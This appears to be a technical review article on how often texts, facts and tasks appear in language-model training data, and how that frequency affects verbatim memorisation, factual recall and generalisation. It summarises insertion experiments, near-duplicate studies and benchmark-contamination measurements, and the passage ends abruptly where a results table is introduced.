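# Memorisation and generalisation in large language models: how the frequency of a task in training data affects performance

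## Background: memorising, generalising and counting examples in training data

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on web pages, books, scientific papers and program code, after which it can answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Researchers call it memorisation when a model's output repeats its training text, and generalisation when the model correctly solves problems that do not appear in that text. The boundary between the two is not always clear. Frequency affects both, since models tend to do better on facts and tasks that are common in their training data than on rare ones.

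### Why common examples carry more weight

The unit of prediction is the token, a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty for a poor prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, write the standard objective as

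L(θ) = E[ Σₜ −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), xₜ is the token at position t, and E is the average over training texts. After each batch of text an optimiser shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula has no separate term for understanding. A change that helps the model recite a passage and a change that helps it work the passage out both count, and they count only by how much they improve the prediction.

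Language models are trained in stages of very unequal size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. Pretraining, the first stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining used a further 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and another 50 or 100 billion then trained the model to handle long documents. Post-training, which shaped how the model responds, consisted of finetuning on worked answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes responses like the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. A kind of problem that is very rare in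 pretraining can still make up a large part of these smaller later stages, so a count that covers only pretraining may badly understate how much a model has trained on it.

Within each stage, some words appear far more often than others. Word frequencies in natural text roughly follow Zipf's law, which *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) states as πₖ ∝ 1/k. This means that the kth most frequent word has a frequency proportional to 1/k, so the hundredth word appears a hundredth as often as the first. Frequency declines slowly enough that the long tail of rare words makes up most of the text. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words that followed the law exactly, the 100 most common words would make up about 43% of all text, and the other 99,900 would make up the remaining 57%.

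The same arithmetic applies to tasks. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, write the training loss for a mixture of tasks as a weighted sum, Σ πₖℓₖ, where ℓₖ is the loss on task k and πₖ is its task frequency, the share of training examples that are instances of it. If one example in a thousand belongs to a task, reducing the loss on that task lowers the total loss by only a thousandth as much, so the training signal for the task is weak.

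How much this slows learning depends partly on the optimiser. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) work through a simplified case in which each class of word has its own parameter. At every step, plain gradient descent multiplies the parameter's distance from its best value by (1 − απₖ), where α is the step size and πₖ is the class's share of the data. With α = 1, a class that makes up 10% of the data has 0.5% of its initial distance left after 50 steps, while a class that makes up 0.1% has 95% left. Larger steps do not help, because they make training unstable on the most common class.

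Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, rescales each update by the size of the gradient, which removes much of this handicap. When Kunstner and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, plain stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all of them. These results only cover how well the model fits its training text. An optimiser cannot add examples to the data, so if a fact appears once, the model has only one wording to learn it from.

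### What counts as memorising

Verbatim memorisation, the plainest sense of the term, is a model's ability to reproduce a specific training text word for word. Researchers usually test for it by splitting a training text in two, prompting the model with the first part and checking whether it produces the second part exactly. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes many variants of this test. Some researchers fix the length of the prompt. Others accept a continuation that differs from the original by a few edits, or ask whether somebody without access to the training data could construct a prompt that makes the model produce the text. The number of samples also matters, because a passage that is absent from the model's most probable continuation may appear when the tester draws many continuations. A figure for the share of a corpus that a model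 has memorised therefore means little without the prompt length, the tolerance for edits and the number of attempts.

A model can also retain the facts in a text without its exact wording. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, call this factual memorisation and test for it by asking questions about facts that the model has seen only inside longer documents. They also describe stylistic memorisation, in which the model retains a text's format and turns of phrase but not its content. Factual memorisation already involves some generalisation, because the questions never have the same wording as the documents.

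Verbatim tests have a further weakness: they pick up a great deal that nobody would call the storage of a particular text. Almost any model will finish a proverb, and it would do so with any one of the proverb's thousands of sources missing. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed a measure that sets such cases aside. They ask how much worse the model would do on a text if that text had not been in the training set:

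mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that results from training on it, and M is performance on the text x. The paper measures performance as accuracy per token, the share of tokens in x for which the model's top guess is right. Retraining for every text would take too much computation, so the researchers trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any given document, roughly 100 of the models had trained on it and 300 had not.

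If the 100 models trained on a local news report average 80% on it and the 300 trained without it average 35%, the report's counterfactual memorisation is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. For a famous nursery rhyme, the averages might be 97% and 96%, which gives 0.01, even though all the models can recite it. Real scores follow the same pattern. An old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, while a notice about stock options scored 0.036. The notice was one of many written from a template, with little changed except the company and the prices.

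The score therefore tends to fall as the number of near-duplicates rises, because removing one copy leaves the others in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the two among about 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate. Verbatim memorisation, by contrast, increases with the number of copies, so two papers using different measures can correctly report opposite effects of frequency on "memorisation".

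A low score is also ambiguous, because the text may be one that any model can predict, or one so garbled that even the models trained on it never learned it. The models were small, with about 112 million parameters, and were trained for 60 passes over their data, which is far from current practice.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still restates the 2021 counterfactual definition as a reference point. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a stricter definition, which treats memorisation as local over-fitting to single strings. Its "contextual" score compares how well a model recalls a string with the best it could have done from learning the language alone, and the paper proves that this score never exceeds the counterfactual one. On this view, some of what the 2021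 formula counts as memorisation may be ordinary learning that the extra text assisted.

### How far a test item lies from the training data

Generalisation means success on items that the model did not see in training. These items vary in how closely they resemble the training data, from a familiar question in new words, to a new question of the same kind (such as another puzzle from the same generator), to a different test of the same skill, to a kind of task with no examples in the training data.

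Kirchenbauer and colleagues built several of these distances into a dataset of documents about invented events. In one version they held back some documents about each event from training, in another all documents in one style (such as news articles), and in a third all documents about certain events. A model that improves on the held-back events never saw the facts about them, so it must have learned how such documents are usually written.

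In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study generalisation in problem solving. They train models on versions of half the items in a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), then test them on the other half and on a separate, related benchmark. They call it shallow generalisation when training improves performance on the other half but not on the related benchmark.

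Distance also depends on what counts as the same problem. For example, a test item might be "Find the sum of all multiples of 3 between 1 and 100", to which the answer is 1,683. The table lists training texts that are related to this item in different ways.

| Relation to the test item | Training text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | A worksheet that includes "Find the sum of all multiples of 3 between 1 and 100." | Contains the item word for word |
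| Near-duplicate | "Find the total of all the multiples of 3 from 1 to 100." | Small edits to the wording |
| Semantic duplicate, same problem | "A theatre has 33 rows. The front row has 3 seats and each row has 3 more than the one before. How many seats are there?" | The same sum, 3 + 6 + … + 99, in another setting |
| Semantic duplicate, wider problem | "Derive a formula for the sum of all multiples of k up to n." | Subsumes the item as a special case |
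| Merely similar | "How many multiples of 3 are there between 1 and 100?" | Supplies one step (there are 33) but not the sum |

The last text shares far more words with the test item than the theatre problem does, but it is the only one that is not a semantic duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a text that shares the test item's logical core, so that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Texts that change only a number are harder to classify. "Find the sum of all multiples of 7 between 1 and 100" differs from the test item by one character and can be solved by the same method, but the answer is now 735. Such changes are useful because a model that had stored only "1,683" would fail.

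### Counting how often something appears

Counting words, word pairs or longer runs of words is the way to measure frequency that takes the least computation. It works on trillions of tokens and reliably finds exact copies, but it misses reworded ones. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published string-matching filters over semantic duplicates they had already confirmed, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Word counts can also be too high, because a count for "Jordan" combines mentions of a country, a river and a basketball player.

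To estimate how common a fact is in training data, researchers often count the documents that mention two entities together, such as a person and a birthplace. Kirchenbauer and colleagues credit influential 2023 work by Kandpal and colleagues with showing a clear relation between how often entities occur together in a corpus and how well a model associates them. They also warn that it is very hard to establish how often a fact itself occurs. A page that names Dante and Florence may be about his birth there or his exile from it. Another page may state where he was born but write "the poet" and "the city", so it won't be counted.

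Searching by meaning gets closer to counting problems. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and texts with similar content have embeddings that point in similar directions. Spiesberger and colleagues computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, they drew candidates from the closest 0.1% of training texts. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared each candidate with the problem and labelled it as posing the same task, posing a wider or narrower one, or being unrelated. For CodeForces, it had a further label for problems that shared only an insight. A stronger model rechecked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged.

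On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge recognised at least 96% of those that posed the same task and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. It was weaker on training problems that subsume the test problem, missing 30.4% of them on CodeForces and 16.5% on MBPP. The judging step is essential because even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60 to 85% were duplicates. The totals are lower bounds, since the search leaves out 99% of the pretraining data and everything below the cut-off. An embedding may also reflect a problem's subject more than its structure, which would place the theatre problem near texts about theatres and far from the underlying sum.

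### Closed data and public stand-ins

All of these methods require the training data, which outsiders do not have for most leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data were among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*), but outsiders cannot use a summary to check whether the data contain a particular problem.

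Outside researchers can estimate how much of a programming language a model has trained on from a public proxy, such as the number of public code repositories in that language. This count probably gets the broad order right, with Python far above an obscure language, but it cannot give the actual share because developers filter, deduplicate and reweight what they collect. For example, Ettinger and colleagues started with 9 trillion tokens of already cleaned text and drew from it a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion, repeating some of the better material.

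The other option is to study models with open data, such as the OLMo family, because researchers can then count examples in the data the model was trained on. The drawback is scale, since Olmo 3 has 7 or 32 billion parameters, and commercial training sets are larger and may contain a different proportion of duplicates. Openness also exposes a developer to embarrassment that closed competitors avoid, and Spiesberger and colleagues caution against taking the duplicates they found in Olmo 3 as a sign that it is unusually contaminated.

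### Correlation with frequency and controlled experiments

Even a perfect count of examples in the training data shows only a correlation between frequency and performance, because common texts are also often simpler, more formulaic and surrounded by more related material than rare ones. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that a model has memorised. In a study of an existing model, it is hard to tell whether the model memorised the sentence because it was repeated or because it was easy.

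Their remedy is to insert texts a known number of times. They assigned book passages, biographies and test questions at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (some smaller sets used fewer levels), added them to corpora of 100 or 500 billion tokens, and trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on these corpora. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts. They also trained companion models on the same corpora without the insertions. Because they assigned the counts at random, easy and hard passages are spread evenly over the groups, and a difference in recall between the groups is an effect of the number of copies.

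Huang and colleagues extended the same logic to whole tasks, adding new ones to the pretraining data of OLMo models at frequencies they chose. Zhang and Emami controlled memorisation more directly. They kept the data fixed and varied the weight of an added loss term that pushes the model towards confident predictions on its training text. This gives evidence about the effects of memorisation, whereas insertion experiments give evidence about its causes.

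Insertion experiments have to be small. The largest corpus Wei and colleagues used has 500 billion tokens, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. Insertion is also a little artificial, because a fact that is common on the web appears in hundreds of wordings and contexts, while an inserted passage is usually repeated word for word. A model may not learn the same thing from the two kinds of repetition. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the inserted texts, so the two can be compared.

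## How the number of copies affects whether a text is memorised

A language model is much more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if the passage appears many times in its training data than if it appears once. Researchers first measured this using copies that already existed on the web, and later by inserting copies themselves. The later experiments confirm the relation, but also show that the same number of copies can produce strong memorisation or none, depending on the size of the corpus and when in training the copies appear.

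### Copies found on the web

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues searched four widely used text collections for repeated text (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, 2021). Near-duplicates made up 3% of the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, and almost 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. One 61-word passage of advice on wedding design appears 61,036 times in C4. Much of the repeated text came from templates, such as flight adverts that differ only in their cities and dates.

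The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on versions with the repeats removed, and generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. In the output of the model trained on the original data, 1.9% of tokens belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. Removing near-duplicate documents cut this to 0.19%, and removing repeated passages cut it to 0.14%. The models trained on the cleaned data predicted new text as well as the model trained on the original data, and sometimes better.

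In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues tested for verbatim memorisation using prompts from training passages. The share of passages that a model completed rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same amount. The share rose in the same way with model size and prompt length. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel let models generate text freely. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

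A thousandfold rise from ten copies is plausible because a model has to get every token right to reproduce a passage, so small gains in the probability of each token multiply. For example, if extra copies raise the average probability of each token in a 50-token passage from 0.80 to 0.92, the probability of the whole passage rises by a factor of (0.92/0.80)⁵⁰, or about 1,080.

### Copies inserted on purpose

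Passages with many copies on the web may also be easier to memorise, so Wei and colleagues assigned the number of copies at random in Hubble. They made the same insertions in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, so the share of the larger corpus taken up by a passage with 64 copies is a fifth of its share of the smaller one. With the larger corpus, memorisation rose more slowly as the number of copies increased on nearly all the tests.

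The paper concludes that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, which is probably right as a rule of thumb. The experiment shows that dilution weakens memorisation, but two corpus sizes are not enough to establish that five copies in 500 billion tokens have the same effect as one copy in 100 billion.

When the copies appear in training matters at least as much as how many there are. Wei and colleagues trained six further models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the texts during only part of each run. When all the copies fell in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, and checkpoints saved during training show memorisation fading after the copies stopped. When all the copies fell in the last quarter, the model memorised more than a model that received them throughout training. The copies were equally concentrated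 in the first and last quarters, so the difference must come from how much other training followed. Anyone who counts copies in a published corpus without knowing the order of training could therefore be badly wrong about which texts the finished model has memorised.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, tested much longer passages. They trained models on 83 billion tokens of educational web pages and books, including groups of 500 book excerpts, each 8,192 tokens long. Every excerpt in a group appeared the same number of times, from 1 to 128 depending on the group. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and checked how much of the rest it reproduced without error. The table shows the longest exact continuation, with the number of excerpts that reached it in brackets.

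| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

After training on 128 copies of each excerpt, the largest model could reproduce 248 excerpts almost in full, while the smallest could reproduce only one to a similar extent. With fewer than eight copies, no model produced an exact continuation of more than 50 tokens.

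The number of copies needed depends on the corpus and on how memorisation is tested, so eight is not a general threshold. Exact recitation misses weaker traces of memorisation. In Hubble, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus gave a Wikipedia passage a measurably higher probability after four copies, but a difference in exact reproduction appeared only at 16.

Xu and colleagues also qualify the older finding that longer prompts improve recall. When the prompt came from the start of an excerpt, 50 tokens worked best for the two smaller models, and longer prompts made recall worse. When the prompt began 64 or 128 tokens into the excerpt, longer prompts helped, but recall was always lower than with a prompt from the start. A tester who prompts only from the middle of documents may miss much memorised text.

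### Copies with small changes

Training corpora contain near-duplicates as well as exact copies. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, follow a template and differ little except in the name and a few facts. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-duplicates of a text add to a model's memorisation of it.

Researchers generated 200 passages of 100 tokens each and chose about half of them by coin toss. They inserted each chosen passage, along with nine altered versions, into a public-domain book and continued training an existing model on these books. They then ran a membership test, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to the 200 original passages to guess which were in the training data. More accurate guesses indicate that the passages left a stronger trace in the model.

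To convert this accuracy into a number of copies, they repeated the training with only exact copies, from one to ten per passage. If an original and its nine altered versions give the same accuracy as 6.4 exact copies, the altered versions are together worth 5.4 exact copies, or 0.6 each. Shilov and colleagues call this figure the exact-duplicate equivalent. It is 1 if an altered version counts as much as an exact copy, and 0 if it adds nothing. The table gives results for GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

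| Change to the 100-token passage | Exact-duplicate equivalent |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Surprisingly, copies with 15 tokens replaced at random strengthen the memory of the original passage more than fluent paraphrases do, even though the replacements wreck its sense. The paraphrases that strengthened it most were those that kept the most wording. On average, GPT-4o's versions shared about 29 four-token runs with the original, compared with about 8 for Llama's. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends far more on wording than on meaning. They found similar results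 when they replaced tokens with three other small models, but they tested paraphrases only on GPT-Neo.

Near-duplicates are common enough for this to matter. The researchers examined passages with about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a public corpus from which its developers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimate that each passage also had around 4,000 further versions within 14 edits. *Mosaic Memory*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), looked at repeated sequences in the Pile, which many memorisation studies have used. About 10% of these sequences had at least as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Carlini and colleagues counted only exact copies in the Pile, so some of the memorisation that their curve attributes to exact copies probably came from near-duplicates.

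### Copies in meaning only

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, find that as models become more capable, a French translation of an English page increasingly counts as a copy, even though the wording is different. They took 1,000 educational web pages and made altered versions of each, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For every text they computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that text would move the model's parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

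In weaker models, a page and its translation were often no more similar than two unrelated English pages, because the gradient mostly reflected surface features such as the language. In stronger models, the translation was consistently closer. The same shift happened during training, and larger models needed fewer steps to reach a given level.

This measurement is closely related to that of Shilov and colleagues, although the two appear to contradict each other. For a small step of plain gradient descent, training on one text lowers the loss on another in proportion to how closely their gradients align. If a paraphrase's gradient has the same length as the original's and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with it, one step on the paraphrase lowers the original's loss about a fifth as much as a step on the original. The exact-duplicate equivalent measures roughly this ratio, and 0.2 is within the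 range that Shilov and colleagues found for paraphrases.

Both results can be true. Kazdan and colleagues show that models come to treat texts with the same meaning as more alike than unrelated texts, but such texts could still count much less than exact copies. It is not yet known whether this holds at larger scale. Shilov and colleagues used models with at most 2.7 billion parameters and inserted their passages only in a short final stage of training. They accept that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning. Repeating their paraphrase test on such models would show whether a paraphrase comes closer to counting as one exact copy.

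Paraphrases may also teach a model facts better than exact copies do, even when they do little to help it recite the text. Wei and colleagues trained one model on biographies in varied wording and another on identical copies. At high numbers of copies, the model trained on varied wording was better at supplying personal details from a name alone.

### Redundancy as well as count

A text can also be partly predictable from the rest of the corpus, even if the rest contains no copy of it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* demonstrates this with an artificial language whose grammar the researchers control. They trained Mistral-7B on data containing three strings that appeared at different frequencies. The model memorised the most frequent string first according to a simple recall test, after 6 passes over the data, and the others after 10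 and 12. The order reversed under the paper's contextual score, which discounts whatever the model could have learned from the rest of the language. The most frequent string used grammar rules that many other strings also used, so the model could predict much of it without having trained on it. Frequent texts on the web probably also resemble many other texts, which makes it hard to say how much of a model's recall comes from the copies.

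In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect of redundancy on the memorisation of natural text. They prompted the Pythia models, an open family trained on the Pile, with the first 32 tokens of about 10,000 passages and scored how much of the next 32 tokens the models reproduced. About 79% of the passages they classed as memorised had low redundancy, which they describe as text whose tokens are hard to predict from one another. When they heavily altered the prompts, the scores of memorised passages fell by 0.6 and those of other passages by only 0.01. The second drop was almost certain to be small, because passages the model could not complete from the original prompt already scored close to zero.

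The 79% figure has a more serious problem. The paper defines redundancy as 1 minus a normalised entropy, where entropy measures how varied the tokens are. This should lie between 0 and 1, but the averages in the paper are between 4 and 4.5. Those values look like plain entropies, for which a low number means repetitive text. If they are, the models memorised repetitive passages more readily, which is the opposite of the paper's main claim but agrees with a line in its abstract that more redundant content is "more memorable". The study is evidence that something besides the number of copies affects memorisation, but it leaves the direction of the effect unclear.

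### What repetition costs

Memorising repeated text can make a model worse at other tasks. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1% of a training set 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of the training data, while the rest appeared once. A model with 800 million parameters then performed only as well as one half its size. The repetition especially damaged the model's ability to copy text from its prompt, as well as its induction heads, the internal circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will come next. The researchers suggest that memorising the repeated data took up capacity that the model would otherwise have used for general skills.

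Smaller amounts of repetition seem harmless. Wei and colleagues report that serious losses in those experiments began when repeated data exceeded about 3% of the corpus. Their own insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller Hubble corpus, and they found no loss of general ability. Repeating the whole training set is much less damaging than repeating a small part of it many times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same data were almost as useful as new data. The benefit of further passes gradually fell to almost nothing.

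Kazdan and colleagues have since found that repeated training data harms larger models more. They trained models with between 34 and 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million web pages, putting each page back after drawing it. The smallest models did about as well with a small pool as with an unlimited supply, but the harm grew rapidly with model size. This was partly because the larger models trained on more documents, so each page in a given pool came up more often. A formula based only on the number of repeats substantially underestimated the harm in the worst case, while one that let the harm grow separately with computing power predicted the loss to within 1% on average. A developer who tests a dataset on small models could therefore miss a problem that appears in the full-sized one.

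The paper's explanation is that larger models get less new information from texts that share a meaning. In its simplified model, n documents drawn evenly from K distinct meanings are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + a(n − 1)/K)

independent documents, where a is the similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning. With a million documents and 100,000 meanings, a similarity of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about 500,000 documents, and a similarity of 0.5 leaves about 167,000. The training experiment does not test this explanation, because it used exact repeats, and two identical texts have a similarity of 1 in any model. Whether paraphrases and translations harm large models in the same way remains an extrapolation.

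If they do, the problem will grow with the size of the corpus. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million web pages that had already been deduplicated, and measured the distance from each page to its nearest neighbour in samples of increasing size. Up to about a million pages, this distance shrank at a predictable rate. Beyond 10 million it shrank much faster, so a large corpus contains many more near-repetitions of meaning than one would predict from a small sample. In a corpus of synthetic text, which developers increasingly use when they run short of human writing, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of the size.

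## How often a fact appears, and whether the model can state it

A model that can recite a passage may still fail to answer a question about it, so researchers measure factual knowledge by asking questions and comparing the answers with how often the relevant facts appear in the training data. Early researchers found that models failed on most rare facts, and usually concluded that the models had never learned them. Newer tests suggest that the strongest models have stored many rare facts but often cannot retrieve them.

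### Documents that link a question to its answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They found these mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to encyclopedia entries. Processing 2.1 terabytes took about three weeks. To check the counts, they read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

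The researchers then tested open models with public training data on trivia questions. BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% correctly when ten documents linked the question to its answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Counts of the question's entity or the answer's entity alone predicted accuracy less well. Among questions with fewer than five linking documents, these simpler counts did not correlate with accuracy.

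Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest linking documents, but that tests reading more than recall. Kandpal and colleagues got better evidence from a retraining experiment. They sampled questions from across the frequency range, deleted every linking document for those questions from the C4 web corpus (about 30% of it), and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that originally had many linking documents, while both did badly on questions that had few. The experiment shows that the documents matter, but it compares keeping all of them with keeping none, so it cannot show the effect of reducing their number from 1,000 to 100.

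The paper's results suggested that making models larger would not be a practical way to improve their recall of rare facts. BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 linking documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line to human accuracy gave a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters, although the paper's introduction puts the figure at 10¹⁵. At one byte each, 10¹⁸ parameters would fill a million terabytes. More varied data did not look promising either, because largely the same facts were common or rare in corpora collected by different teams.

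Retrieval, which added three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to the prompt, helped more. It improved accuracy at every frequency, most of all for rare facts. The extrapolation is now mainly of historical interest. It relied on the assumption that training methods would stay the same, and the tests behind it did not distinguish facts the model lacked from facts it had stored but failed to recall.

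### Exposures and rewording in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated storing a fact from using it by training small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained a model on all the biographies, finetuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested whether it could answer questions about the other half.

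A model trained on one biography per person, repeated word for word hundreds of times, learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. With five biographies per person, in varied wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Varying the wording but not the order gave 41%, and five shuffled versions of the same six sentences gave 70%. The training settings were the same throughout, so the gain came from variety, not extra training.

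To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on a single fixed biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, as if it had learned that "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta". This link doesn't help the model answer a question that gives only the person's name. When the model had trained on varied and shuffled biographies, a classifier could identify the employer from the model's internal state at the person's name.

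Including questions in pretraining can also help a model state facts, even without reworded biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining from the start, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, although each person had only one fixed biography. But questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture, which is far from normal practice. Rewording the biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. On the web, the many differently worded pages about celebrities may therefore make facts about obscure people easier to extract.

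Later work supports the importance of wording. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same dataset, treats varied text as crucial for acquiring knowledge beyond memorisation. The Hubble experiments with varied biographies suggest the same for larger models.

The number of facts a model can hold also depends on how often each one appears in training. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) count each appearance of a fact as one exposure, whatever its wording. They measure knowledge in bits. Picking one university out of 300 takes about 8.2 bits, and one person's details, leaving out the name, take about 47.6. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At those rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of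 roughly 4.2 million people after 1,000 exposures, or 2.1 million after 100. Rewording took up no extra capacity, since a thousand different versions of a biography worked slightly better than a thousand repeats of one.

A tenfold drop in frequency therefore only halves what a model stores, as long as the training data contain only useful facts. The loss is much larger when the data also contain other text. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which seven-eighths of the tokens were "junk". The table compares how much useful knowledge these models stored with the amount stored by a model trained on 100 exposures to each fact and no junk.

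| Exposures to each useful fact, with junk | Useful knowledge stored, relative to 100 exposures without junk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 300 | 33% |
| 600 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 77% |

Even 1,000 exposures with junk text in the training data left the model with less useful knowledge than 100 exposures without junk. Marking each useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, raised the figure at 100 exposures from 5% to about 50%. Facts in a web corpus always compete with other text, so neither 100 nor 1,000 exposures can be used as a threshold there.

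### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap between storage and use in commercial models. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club).

To test whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers show it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears and ask it to continue. In a second version, a question replaces the passage's last sentence. The model attempts each version eight times, and a fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable attempts at either version are correct. The recall test has no passage and consists of four questions, two that ask for the club and two that ask for the band. The model must get most attempts right on each question. The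 researchers run the recall test with and without "thinking", in which the model generates intermediate text before it answers. They always test encoding without thinking, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts.

The strongest models in the study, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of them (26–34% in the paper's results section). With thinking, they still failed on 11–12%. Larger models encoded far more of the facts. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither encoded nor recalled fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

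Calderon and colleagues used page views as a stand-in for frequency and compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The table gives the results for Gemini-3-Pro.

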